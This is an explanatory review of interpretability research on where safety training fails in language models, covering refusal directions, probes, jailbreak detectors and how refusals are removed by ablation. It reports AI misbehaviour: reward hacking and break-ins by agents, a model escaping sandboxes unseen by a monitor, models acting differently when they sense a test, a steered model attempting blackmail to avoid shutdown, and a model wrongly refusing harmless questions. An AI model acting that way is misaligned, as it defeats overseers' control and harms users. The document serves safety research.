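# Searching for Trigger Patterns and Internal Signatures of Alignment Failures in Language Models

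## Safety training, jailbreaks and directions in a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. This training mostly works, but sometimes the model gives help it should have declined or takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Researchers who study these failures look for the inputs that trigger them and for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that marks them.

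### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and looks up a vector for each: a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from the tokens up to and including the current one, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this for the token at position $i$ and layer $l$ as

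$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The vector $x_i^{(l)}$ is the model's activation, or hidden state, at layer $l$ and token $i$. At each token position, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

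A prompt of 500 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 16,000 activation vectors before the model generates any output, and a pattern may appear in only some of them. Arditi and colleagues concentrated on the few tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. Chat software inserts these tokens to mark whose turn it is, and by the time the model reaches them, it has processed the whole request but has not started its reply.

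### Why researchers treat properties as directions

A list of several thousand numbers is unreadable as it stands. Most work on activations gets around this by way of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a feature (a property of the input or of the model's own state) corresponds to a direction, meaning a unit vector in the space of possible activations. In the version that *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses, an activation is a weighted sum,

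$$h = b + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j,$$

where $b$ is the same for every input, each $v_j$ is the direction for one interpretable property, and $\alpha_j$ is how strongly that property is present.

The idea draws heavily on work with word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers noticed in 2013 that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. The way networks are built also gives reasons to expect directions to carry meaning. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that most of a network's operations multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant, and that these operations distort directions little. Networks also rescale their activations at regular intervals, which changes a vector's length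 more than its direction.

The hypothesis has limits that matter to anyone looking for a mark of failure. Lee and colleagues list features that models store in other shapes, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle, and the numbers in an addition problem, which lie on a spiral. The strong claim that every feature is a direction is therefore almost certainly false. The weaker claim that some features are directions has plenty of support, but it is hard to refute because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature the claim doesn't cover.

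What a classifier can read from a model's activations can depend heavily on the categories the researcher chooses. In one of the survey's cases, researchers used a linear classifier to read the board from the activations of a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The classifier was right only 62 to 75% of the time when it labelled stones as black or white, but 99% of the time when it labelled them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. "Harmful request" is also a researcher's category, and a model may divide requests up differently. Lee and colleagues argue that every claim about what can be read from activations should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. The best place is often near the middle. In one study they cite, which tested six properties, including refusal, in a 28-layer model, the 15th layer gave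 the best results.

### Measuring a direction and changing it

The basic operations can be done by hand if a model's activations have two entries instead of thousands. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) on a set of harmful requests and (1, 1) on a set of harmless ones. The difference in means is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the corresponding direction, (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose a new prompt has activation (2, 1). Its projection, which is how far it extends along the direction, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. This is closer to the harmless average's projection of 1.4 than to the harmful average's 6.4, so the prompt looks harmless.

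A probe is a small classifier that uses such a reading to label a prompt. It learns its own weights from labelled examples. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and a constant of −3.9, the dividing line falls halfway between the two averages. The new prompt then scores −1.9, which the logistic function converts into a 13% probability of "harmful".

Projections and probes measure a model's activations without changing them, while steering adds a direction to the activations as the model runs. Adding the full difference (3, 4) to (2, 1) gives (5, 5), and the projection rises from 2 to 7. Ablation removes the direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. If the model's behaviour then changes, the direction helped produce it, or at least the edit disturbed something that did.

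All of this assumes that the researcher knows which property to look for and has examples of it. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require either. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions from many activations and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. For example, it might rewrite (2, 1) as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6), with a coefficient of zero for every other direction. A person then has to work out what each direction represents.

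Researchers at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) find them useful for discovering things nobody expected, but think that a researcher who already has a specific target does better to build a dataset for it. They had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but those probes mostly did not. Steering vectors and probes also need labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to avoid needing either a sparse autoencoder or labels by selecting individual MLP neurons. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data.

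Each method outputs a score, and a detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, so flagging 45 out of 50 is a recall of 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, so 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless conversations is a rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so random guessing gives 0.5. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless cases score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83.

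Recall is the harder of these numbers to establish, because someone must first find the failures independently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem with a monitor built to detect models cheating on tests. AISI used cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed, and reported its counts of cheating as a lower bound.

### What safety training changes, and how it fails

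After pretraining, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the common methods developers then use to shape its behaviour: supervised training on example dialogues, reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI (in which written principles guide the feedback) and optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers. These methods make the model likely to refuse harmful requests, but they do not remove its ability to answer them. When Arditi and colleagues ablated one direction, the refusal direction, in 13 open chat models, the models answered requests that they would otherwise have declined.

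How a model computes its refusals depends on how it learned them. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train each of three models, with eight or nine billion parameters, to refuse. Training on written reasoning that justified the safety decision produced a distinct kind of internal computation in all three models. No method produced refusals that were at once spread over many components, learned without reducing general ability, and correctable with small edits. A pattern that marks failed refusals in one model may therefore be missing from another that was trained differently, even when the two behave alike.

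The best-known failure of safety training is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what it would refuse if asked plainly. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, and others add text that a computer search has optimised against the model. Someone with more control than an ordinary user can also start the model's answer for it, change how it selects tokens, or retrain it on a handful of examples. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts these among the simple methods that reliably defeat safety training. Defences have nevertheless improved. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly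 a 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way past every system they tested.

A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody plants in a model during training, for example by adding doctored examples to the data. The behaviour appears only when the input contains its trigger. A coding assistant with a backdoor might insert a security hole when a particular string appears in the file and write sound code otherwise. The user who types the string may not know what it does. Testers are unlikely to find the trigger by chance, so some researchers scan the model itself for traces of one.

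Models can also misbehave without an attacker. Much of this misbehaviour is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. A configuration mistake made one AISI test of hacking ability impossible to solve. The model being tested tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, and it set off a security alert. In a larger case in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes the break-in as reconnaissance to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

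These failures differ in what a researcher can compare. A jailbroken request usually has a natural counterpart, since the same request in plain words produces a refusal, and the researcher can compare the activations from the two. Making this comparison for a backdoor requires the trigger, which the researcher does not have. An agent that cheats on a test has usually had no harmful request to refuse, so the researcher must first decide what it should have done.

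### Why read activations when the model writes text

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and this chain of thought is easier to read than activations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring it for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. It also warns that this advantage may not last as training changes or models continue to scale.

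By December 2026 there was evidence that AI agents were becoming harder to oversee. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used AISI's pre-release tests of models to track the properties that make oversight possible, and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

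Monitoring models' actions has also become less dependable. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model declined to try. It measures what the model can do when told to escape, and the study has no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

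Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how a network works. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, explains that the team now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that more of a model's thinking takes place without appearing in words, which makes it more urgent to build and test monitors that inspect activations directly. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigating such an incident often depends on knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted.

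Activations have already revealed information that a model's text did not. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes using a second model to translate activations into English during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The translations sometimes indicated that the model believed it was being tested, though it never wrote this. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests, but the rate rose to about 8% when researchers steered it away from the direction linked to recognising a test. Nanda, Engels and colleagues, who recount the episode, regard it as a success for interpretability. They also note that it is difficult to show that such a change comes from suppressing the model's awareness of the test rather than from a side effect of altering its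 activations.

### A mark of failure, or something that often accompanies it

Research on this subject has to determine whether an internal pattern reliably marks the moment a model's safety training fails or only often accompanies such failures. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a feature can be read from the activations from the claim that the model uses it to produce its output, which papers tend to conflate. A probe can establish the first claim, but the second requires an intervention such as steering or ablation.

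Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results, describes a small experiment in which two features that both seemed to mean "green" had different effects on a model's answer. The features responded to similar texts and favoured similar words, and both were active when the model was asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect, because that feature dealt with green as a numerical colour code. Inhibiting it changed the answer only when the question asked for the code.

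The same researchers then tried strengthening several features related to desperation, in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant is about to be shut down and holds compromising information about the person responsible. Strengthening one feature led the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to attempt blackmail. The others had no effect, though their usual descriptions were much the same. A monitor built on one of those others might still give useful warnings, as long as the feature was usually active when the model attempted blackmail. But the model could also blackmail someone while that feature was inactive, and the monitor would miss it.

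## Defining the failure and what would count as its signature

A classifier that uses activations to tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones may have learned to detect the odd format of the prompts, the harmful content of the requests, the combination of the two that makes an attempted attack, or the success of the attack. Only a successful attack is a failure of safety training. If a model refuses a request for help with counterfeiting that is embedded in a page of role-play instructions, its training has worked, even if its activations were unusual.

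Many jailbreak attempts fail. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tried 35 attack methods on five open models and trained probes to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones. The median method succeeded between 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model. A collection of jailbreak prompts may therefore consist mostly of prompts that the model under study would refuse, and the only way to tell which ones is to run them.

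### Four comparison sets

An attack's wrapper is the text it adds around a request. Four sets of prompts are enough to distinguish the possible causes of a detector's alarms, because each cause alone would produce alarms on a different combination of sets.

| Set of prompts | Responds to odd format | Responds to harmful content | Responds to attempted attacks | Responds to successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
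| Plain harmful requests, refused | no alarm | alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Wrapped harmful requests, refused | alarm | alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| Wrapped harmful requests, answered | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Harmless requests in the same wrappers | alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

The plain requests also show whether the model had a refusal to bypass. If a model answers a harmful request that is stated plainly, its training never covered that request, so an answer to the wrapped version isn't a jailbreak.

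The sets also need to match in other ways. Wrapped requests that a model answers may be milder than those it refuses, so a detector could score well by measuring how harmful a request is. Kirch and colleagues reduced this problem by applying every attack method to the same 300 harmful requests. *Before the Last Token* (2026) used the same harmful requests with and without jailbreak wrappers, along with harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

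Some public datasets supply part of the design. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) provides direct and disguised versions of both harmful and harmless queries, including 78,706 harmless queries that look like jailbreaks. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, control the wording more tightly. They had Anthropic's Claude write requests in pairs, one harmful and the other harmless, with as much shared wording as it could manage. In one pair, the harmful question is about printing passable banknotes at home and the harmless one is about printing stage money. They then put both requests into the same jailbreak wrapper, chosen from 261, so that only the request differs. However, every example in this second dataset ends with the same refusal, so a probe trained on it can learn to recognise harm through a disguise but not what a successful attack looks like.

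Researchers also have to decide which replies count as successful jailbreaks. Kirch and colleagues used an automatic grader that counts a reply as a success if it fulfils the request, even with warnings attached, but excludes vague or incoherent replies. A looser rule would count garbled text as a success, and the detector might then learn to recognise garbling.

A detector can score well by recognizing the format of harmful prompts rather than their content. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless but keep the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless versions, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-4o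 reworded those versions to break up the familiar phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% of the ones tested as harmless.

The same thing happens with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, built a classifier from seven numbers describing only the position in the conversation and the lengths of its texts. Without any access to the model, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. Probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of otherwise identical conversations without an injection, and 98% of harmless notices in the attack's formatting. Adding such cases to the training data as negatives cut these rates to 17% and 11% in applications the probes had seen during training. Here too, a positive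 label meant that the agent had read injected text, though agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9 to 30% of runs.

### A definition and six tests

Let $h_t^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$. A score $s$ turns this vector into a single number, such as a projection or a probe's output. With a threshold $\tau$, the condition for an alarm is

$$s\big(h_t^{(l)}\big) > \tau.$$

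If a failure lowers the projection, as it might for a refusal direction, reversing the sign of $s$ keeps the rule the same. The alarm rate on a set of prompts $A$ is then

$$a(A) = P\big(s(h_t^{(l)}) > \tau \mid A\big).$$

A signature of a successful jailbreak should have an alarm rate near 1 on wrapped requests that the model answers, and near 0 on the other three sets. The researcher has to define the failure and choose the score, layer, token and threshold before testing. With 32 layers and five candidate tokens, there are 160 combinations to try, and the best one may look good by luck.

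Six tests follow from this definition and from researchers' two uses for a signature, monitoring a model and explaining its failures.

1. The score separates successful attacks from failed ones, with similar requests and wrappers on both sides.
2. It raises few alarms on harmless look-alikes, including harmless requests in the same wrappers.
3. It passes the threshold before the model begins to give harmful help, or as it begins.
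4. It works on kinds of attack that played no part in choosing the score, layer, token or threshold.
5. Changing the pattern changes the outcome. Removing it from a successful attack should bring back the refusal, for example, or adding it to a refused request should produce an answer.
6. The pattern depends on safety training. In a version of the model without that training, it is missing or has no comparable effect.

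A monitor needs the first four, with some exceptions. A monitor meant only to catch attempts doesn't have to separate successes from failures, though its alarm count then includes failed attempts. One used to review old conversations can rely on a signal that appears after the harmful text. But the signal a monitor uses does not have to be a cause of the failure. Heart rate, an example from *Use and usability* (2026), carries information about a person's excitement, and would do so even if slowing the heart did not calm anyone.

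Explaining why the model answered requires the fifth test because, as Lee and colleagues point out, being able to read a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criteria, under which a pattern counts as a representation only if it carries information about a property and the model uses that information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises Harding's third criterion, that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. A jailbreak, for example, might succeed because the model misrepresents a harmful request as harmless.

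To explain a failure of safety training in particular, the pattern must also depend on that training. It must appear before the harmful answer begins, since a pattern that appears only afterward cannot have started the answer. The explanation doesn't have to cover unseen attacks, provided it is clear which attacks it does cover. It can still hold if the pattern also appears when the same wrapper contains a harmless request, because the wrapper might suppress refusal whatever the request is.

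Because a model samples its tokens randomly, it can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. The activations on the prompt are the same both times, so a score computed from them can at best estimate how likely a failure is. Telling the two runs apart requires activations from the reply.

### A near-perfect score that misses the failure

In an invented example, a researcher collects 1,000 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 ordinary harmless ones, and builds a detector that flags 950 of the jailbreaks and 10 of the harmless prompts. Its recall is 95% and its false-positive rate is 1%. Using the binary flag as the score, and counting ties as half, gives an AUROC of 0.97.

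The researcher then runs the jailbreak prompts on the model, finds that it answers 200 of them and refuses 800, and adds two more sets.

| Set of prompts (invented counts) | Prompts | Alarms | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Plain harmful requests, refused | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| Harmless requests in the same wrappers | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| Wrapped harmful requests, refused | 800 | 760 | 95% |
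| Wrapped harmful requests, answered | 200 | 190 | 95% |

The score's AUROC for telling successful attacks from failed ones is 0.50, no better than guessing. Of the 950 jailbreak prompts that set off an alarm, 190 (20%) succeeded, the same rate as for all the jailbreak prompts. So once someone knows that a prompt is a jailbreak, the alarm doesn't help them predict whether it will succeed. This is because the score responds to the wrapper and not to what is inside it, as the last three rows show.

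Sorting the attacks by outcome helps only if the failed ones stay in the comparison. If the researcher compares only the 200 successful attacks with the ordinary prompts, recall is still 95%, the false-positive rate 1%, and the AUROC 0.97, so the result would look like a detector of successful jailbreaks.

### The trace that jailbreak prompts leave

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) looked for a signature in eight models. Three were base models, which have only been pretrained, and three were instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions. The seventh was an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model modified to remove its refusals. The eighth was Mamba, whose architecture does not use attention.

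For each layer they stacked the activations of $N$ prompts, each with $T$ tokens and $d$ numbers per token, into a three-dimensional array, or tensor, $\mathcal{X}$. They then approximated it as a sum of 20 simple components:

$$\mathcal{X} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r.$$

Each component has three lists that give its strength in each prompt ($a_r$), at each token position ($b_r$) and in each entry of the activation vector ($c_r$). The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying one number from each list to get the component's contribution to the matching entry of the array. This reduces a prompt of 500 tokens, with 4,000 numbers per token, from two million numbers to 20, one for its strength in each component. Kadali and Papalexakis repeated the analysis on the outputs of the attention step and trained a small classifier on the 20 numbers to label prompts as jailbreak or benign.

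The classifier did well on all eight models, from early layers onward. It meets the timing test in a limited sense, since it uses activations from the prompt, before the model replies. But its labels record the type of prompt, not whether the attack worked, so the result doesn't address how successful attacks differ from failed ones. The harmless prompts also lacked the jailbreaks' wrappers. The attacks were mainly role-play, persona and override prompts, and none were optimised against a model by computer search, so it remains unclear whether the classifier would transfer to new kinds of attack. Kadali and Papalexakis decline to treat good separation at a layer as evidence that the layer causes jailbreaks.

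They treat the pattern's presence across all these models as a strength, which it is for a detector of jailbreak prompts, but it is evidence against the pattern being a sign of bypassed safety training. A base model has no refusal training to bypass, and the abliterated model has lost its refusals. If the pattern appears in both, processing the prompt is enough to produce it. Jailbreak prompts tend to be long, assign the model a character and talk about rules, and representing these features is useful for predicting text. Wang and colleagues found something similar for probes trained on harmful and harmless requests. On data like the training data, the probes were 99.2 to 99.6% accurate for three base models and 99.5 to 99.6% accurate for their instruction-tuned versions.

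Such a pattern could still be part of how a jailbreak works. Safety training might attach refusal to something the model already represented, and a jailbreak might break that link. To show this, researchers would need to find a difference between the base and trained models, such as an intervention on the pattern that changes refusal in one and has no comparable effect in the other. A base model may be an imperfect control, though. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Qwen models already refuse a substantial share of requests before instruction tuning, probably because their pretraining data contains examples of refusals or similar text.

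Kadali and Papalexakis also tested an intervention on the abliterated Llama model. For each prompt, the classifier estimated the probability at every layer that the prompt was a jailbreak, and the model skipped layers where this exceeded 0.7. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 78 no longer produced harmful answers, while 94 of 100 benign prompts still got normal ones. Skipping only the attention steps blocked 61 jailbreaks and preserved 92 benign answers. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that layer skipping did not block used personas or role-play, often with instructions repeated throughout the prompt.

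This shows that the score can guide an intervention that stops many harmful answers and leaves most ordinary ones alone. It is weaker evidence that the pattern causes jailbreaks, because truncated, repetitive or incoherent output counted as a successful defence, and skipping layers can easily produce such output. Most benign prompts kept their answers, but the model skips only the layers that the classifier flags, so the 94% may largely reflect how rarely the classifier flags layers on benign prompts. It would help to skip the same number of randomly chosen layers on the jailbreak prompts, and to count how many of those 100 prompts drew harmful answers with no layers skipped, but Kadali and Papalexakis report neither comparison. They chose the abliterated model so that built-in refusals would not blur the result, but this also means the experiment can't show that skipping layers restores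 a refusal that a jailbreak had suppressed.

### Harmfulness directions that form before safety training

Copies of a model saved throughout training can show more closely what safety training adds. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Maruyama and Pace used 39 saved copies of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. For each copy, they computed difference-in-means directions at layer 15 between harmless prompts and seven categories of harmful ones, such as violence and privacy violation.

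On test prompts from the same datasets, the AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing. Even random weights give different words different vectors, and harmful and harmless prompts use different words. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with new vocabulary, the early AUROC for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy it stayed near its maximum, so the rewriting must have left some other cue in place.

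Maruyama and Pace then used the matched prompts from Wang and colleagues, in which the harmless versions keep the structure of the harmful ones. AUROC was close to chance for the untrained model and rose over training roughly as one would expect if the model were learning about harm. The high early scores returned with the reworded harmless versions, because the harmful and harmless prompts again differed in phrasing. Wu and Wei found the same kind of problem in all 14 public safety datasets they checked. A classifier based only on words, with no information from the model, could separate the labels in every dataset, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00.

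A high AUROC from a single labelling is weaker evidence than it seems. When Maruyama and Pace randomly swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" labels over 20 runs, the average AUROC was 0.51, about what chance predicts. But the spread between runs grew late in training, and single runs could score very high or very low. In a well-organised activation space, a small accidental imbalance in the labels can line up with a real difference between the prompts. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels is an easy way to check for this.

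The directions also became more stable as pretraining went on. Directions from the first 10,000 steps worked on other pretraining copies but degraded on the models trained to follow instructions. Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked on both later pretraining copies and the finished chat model, and directions from the finished model worked on pretraining copies from about the same step onward. This comparison used the ordinary test prompts, so word cues may inflate the scores. Still, it suggests that much of what a harmfulness direction picks up is in place before anyone trains the model to refuse, and that finding such a direction in a chat model is weak evidence about its safety training.

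The directions shifted most between the base model and the first round of instruction training, and that shift lasted through the later rounds. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, which also followed this model through its training stages, concludes that such training reorganises how the model encodes harmfulness as well as teaching it when to refuse.

Maruyama and Pace found further evidence by steering the model. They added directions from six stages of training to the activations of the finished chat model, which normally refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. The earliest directions tended to produce nonsense. Those from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate modestly and predictably, and those taken after instruction training changed it far more. Steering towards harmfulness could make the model refuse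 nearly everything, but steering the other way lowered refusals only a little, which is consistent with harmfulness being one of several inputs to refusal.

Safety training may connect harmfulness to refusal, but the steering results have another possible explanation. All the steering was done in the finished model, and directions from that model or its close relatives may fit its activations better. Steering the base model with the same directions would test the first explanation more directly, provided the base model refuses often enough for a change to show.

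## Extracting directions for harm and refusal and testing them by intervention

The conclusions researchers can draw from a steering experiment depend on how they obtained the direction. Most use a procedure that Arditi and colleagues applied in 2024 to chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts at many places in each model, then kept the direction that affected refusals most without disturbing much else.

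### From two sets of prompts to one direction

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful requests from published safety tests and 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset. For each layer $l$ and each template token $i$ between the request and the reply, they computed the average activation on the harmful prompts, $\mu_i^{(l)}$, and on the harmless ones, $\nu_i^{(l)}$. The difference in means and the corresponding unit vector are

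$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

In two dimensions, if the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0) and the direction is (1, 0). The second entry of the direction is 0 because its average is the same in both sets.

Any average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts stays in the direction, even if it is unrelated to harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every harmful prompt taken from the popular AdvBench dataset ended in a full stop, while almost none of the Alpaca instructions had any final punctuation. A classifier based only on final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before computing any directions.

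The subtraction gives one candidate for every combination of layer and token. Arditi and colleagues chose among them by their effect on behaviour, using another 32 prompts of each kind. This gives some protection against directions that record only punctuation, because such a direction is unlikely to control refusals. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, repeated the procedure and spelled out the selection rules. They scored refusal by the probability $P$ that the model gives to tokens that typically open a refusal:

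$$\text{refusal score} = \log P - \log(1 - P).$$

A refusal probability of 95% gives a refusal score of about 2.9, and 5% gives −2.9. Kim and colleagues required that adding a candidate on harmless prompts produce a positive score, meaning a refusal probability above one half. Ablating it on harmless prompts had to leave the model's output probabilities nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. They also discarded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may simply favour particular output words. They chose the remaining candidate whose ablation most lowered the refusal score on harmful prompts.

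The two interventions are

$$\text{addition: } x' = x + r, \qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}x).$$

Arditi and colleagues added the full difference $r$ at every token, but only at the layer it came from. They ablated the direction at every token and every layer so that later layers could not reintroduce it. In the example, ablation turns an activation of (2.5, 0.4) into (0, 0.4). Adding (2, 0) to a harmless prompt's activation of (1.2, 0.7) gives (3.2, 0.7), close to the harmful average.

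Ablation sets the projection of every prompt to 0, but harmless prompts in this example have an average projection of 1. The model then runs in a state that neither harmful nor harmless prompts normally produce, which is one reason to check its behaviour on harmless prompts as well.

### Removing refusals and inducing them

Arditi and colleagues tested the ablation on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, but after the direction was ablated, the models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers instead. The researchers checked each reply for typical refusal phrases and also used a separate model to classify it as safe or unsafe, because a reply without a refusal phrase may still be harmless.

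They then added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and they began to refuse these too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

The ablated models scored nearly as well as the original models on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, but consistently worse on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Some TruthfulQA questions deal with conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so they are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

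Kim and colleagues reproduced this result with newly extracted directions in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Ablating them raised the share of JailbreakBench requests that the models complied with from 2–8% to 77–100%. General damage from removing a direction does not explain such effects. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) ablated up to ten random directions in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and their refusal rates stayed exactly the same. Random ablation mattered only in the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, where it raised the rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%. Experiments on very small models therefore particularly need this control.

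### What "necessary and sufficient" establishes

In experiments by Arditi and colleagues, ablating the direction throughout the model prevented most refusals of plainly harmful requests, and adding enough of it caused refusals of harmless ones. They called the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Neither result shows that the direction is the only one involved.

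Suppose a model refuses when two internal signals add up to more than 4, and a harmful request produces signals of 3 and 2. Removing either signal stops the refusal, so each is necessary. Adding 5 to either signal during a harmless request causes a refusal, so each is sufficient. A researcher who had found only one of them could easily conclude that it alone controls refusal.

Whether a model needs the direction to withhold harmful answers can also depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Arditi and colleagues edited Llama-2 models' weights so that no component could write along the direction, which is equivalent to ablating it, and tested the models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard collection. Without a system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests and the 70-billion-parameter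 model to 62.9%. With the default system prompt, these figures were only 22.6% and 4.4%, so both models mostly withheld harmful answers even without the direction.

The intervention doesn't show what the direction represents either. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Gemma's reply about yoga is consistent with that possibility, because the model presented yoga as dangerous rather than simply declining.

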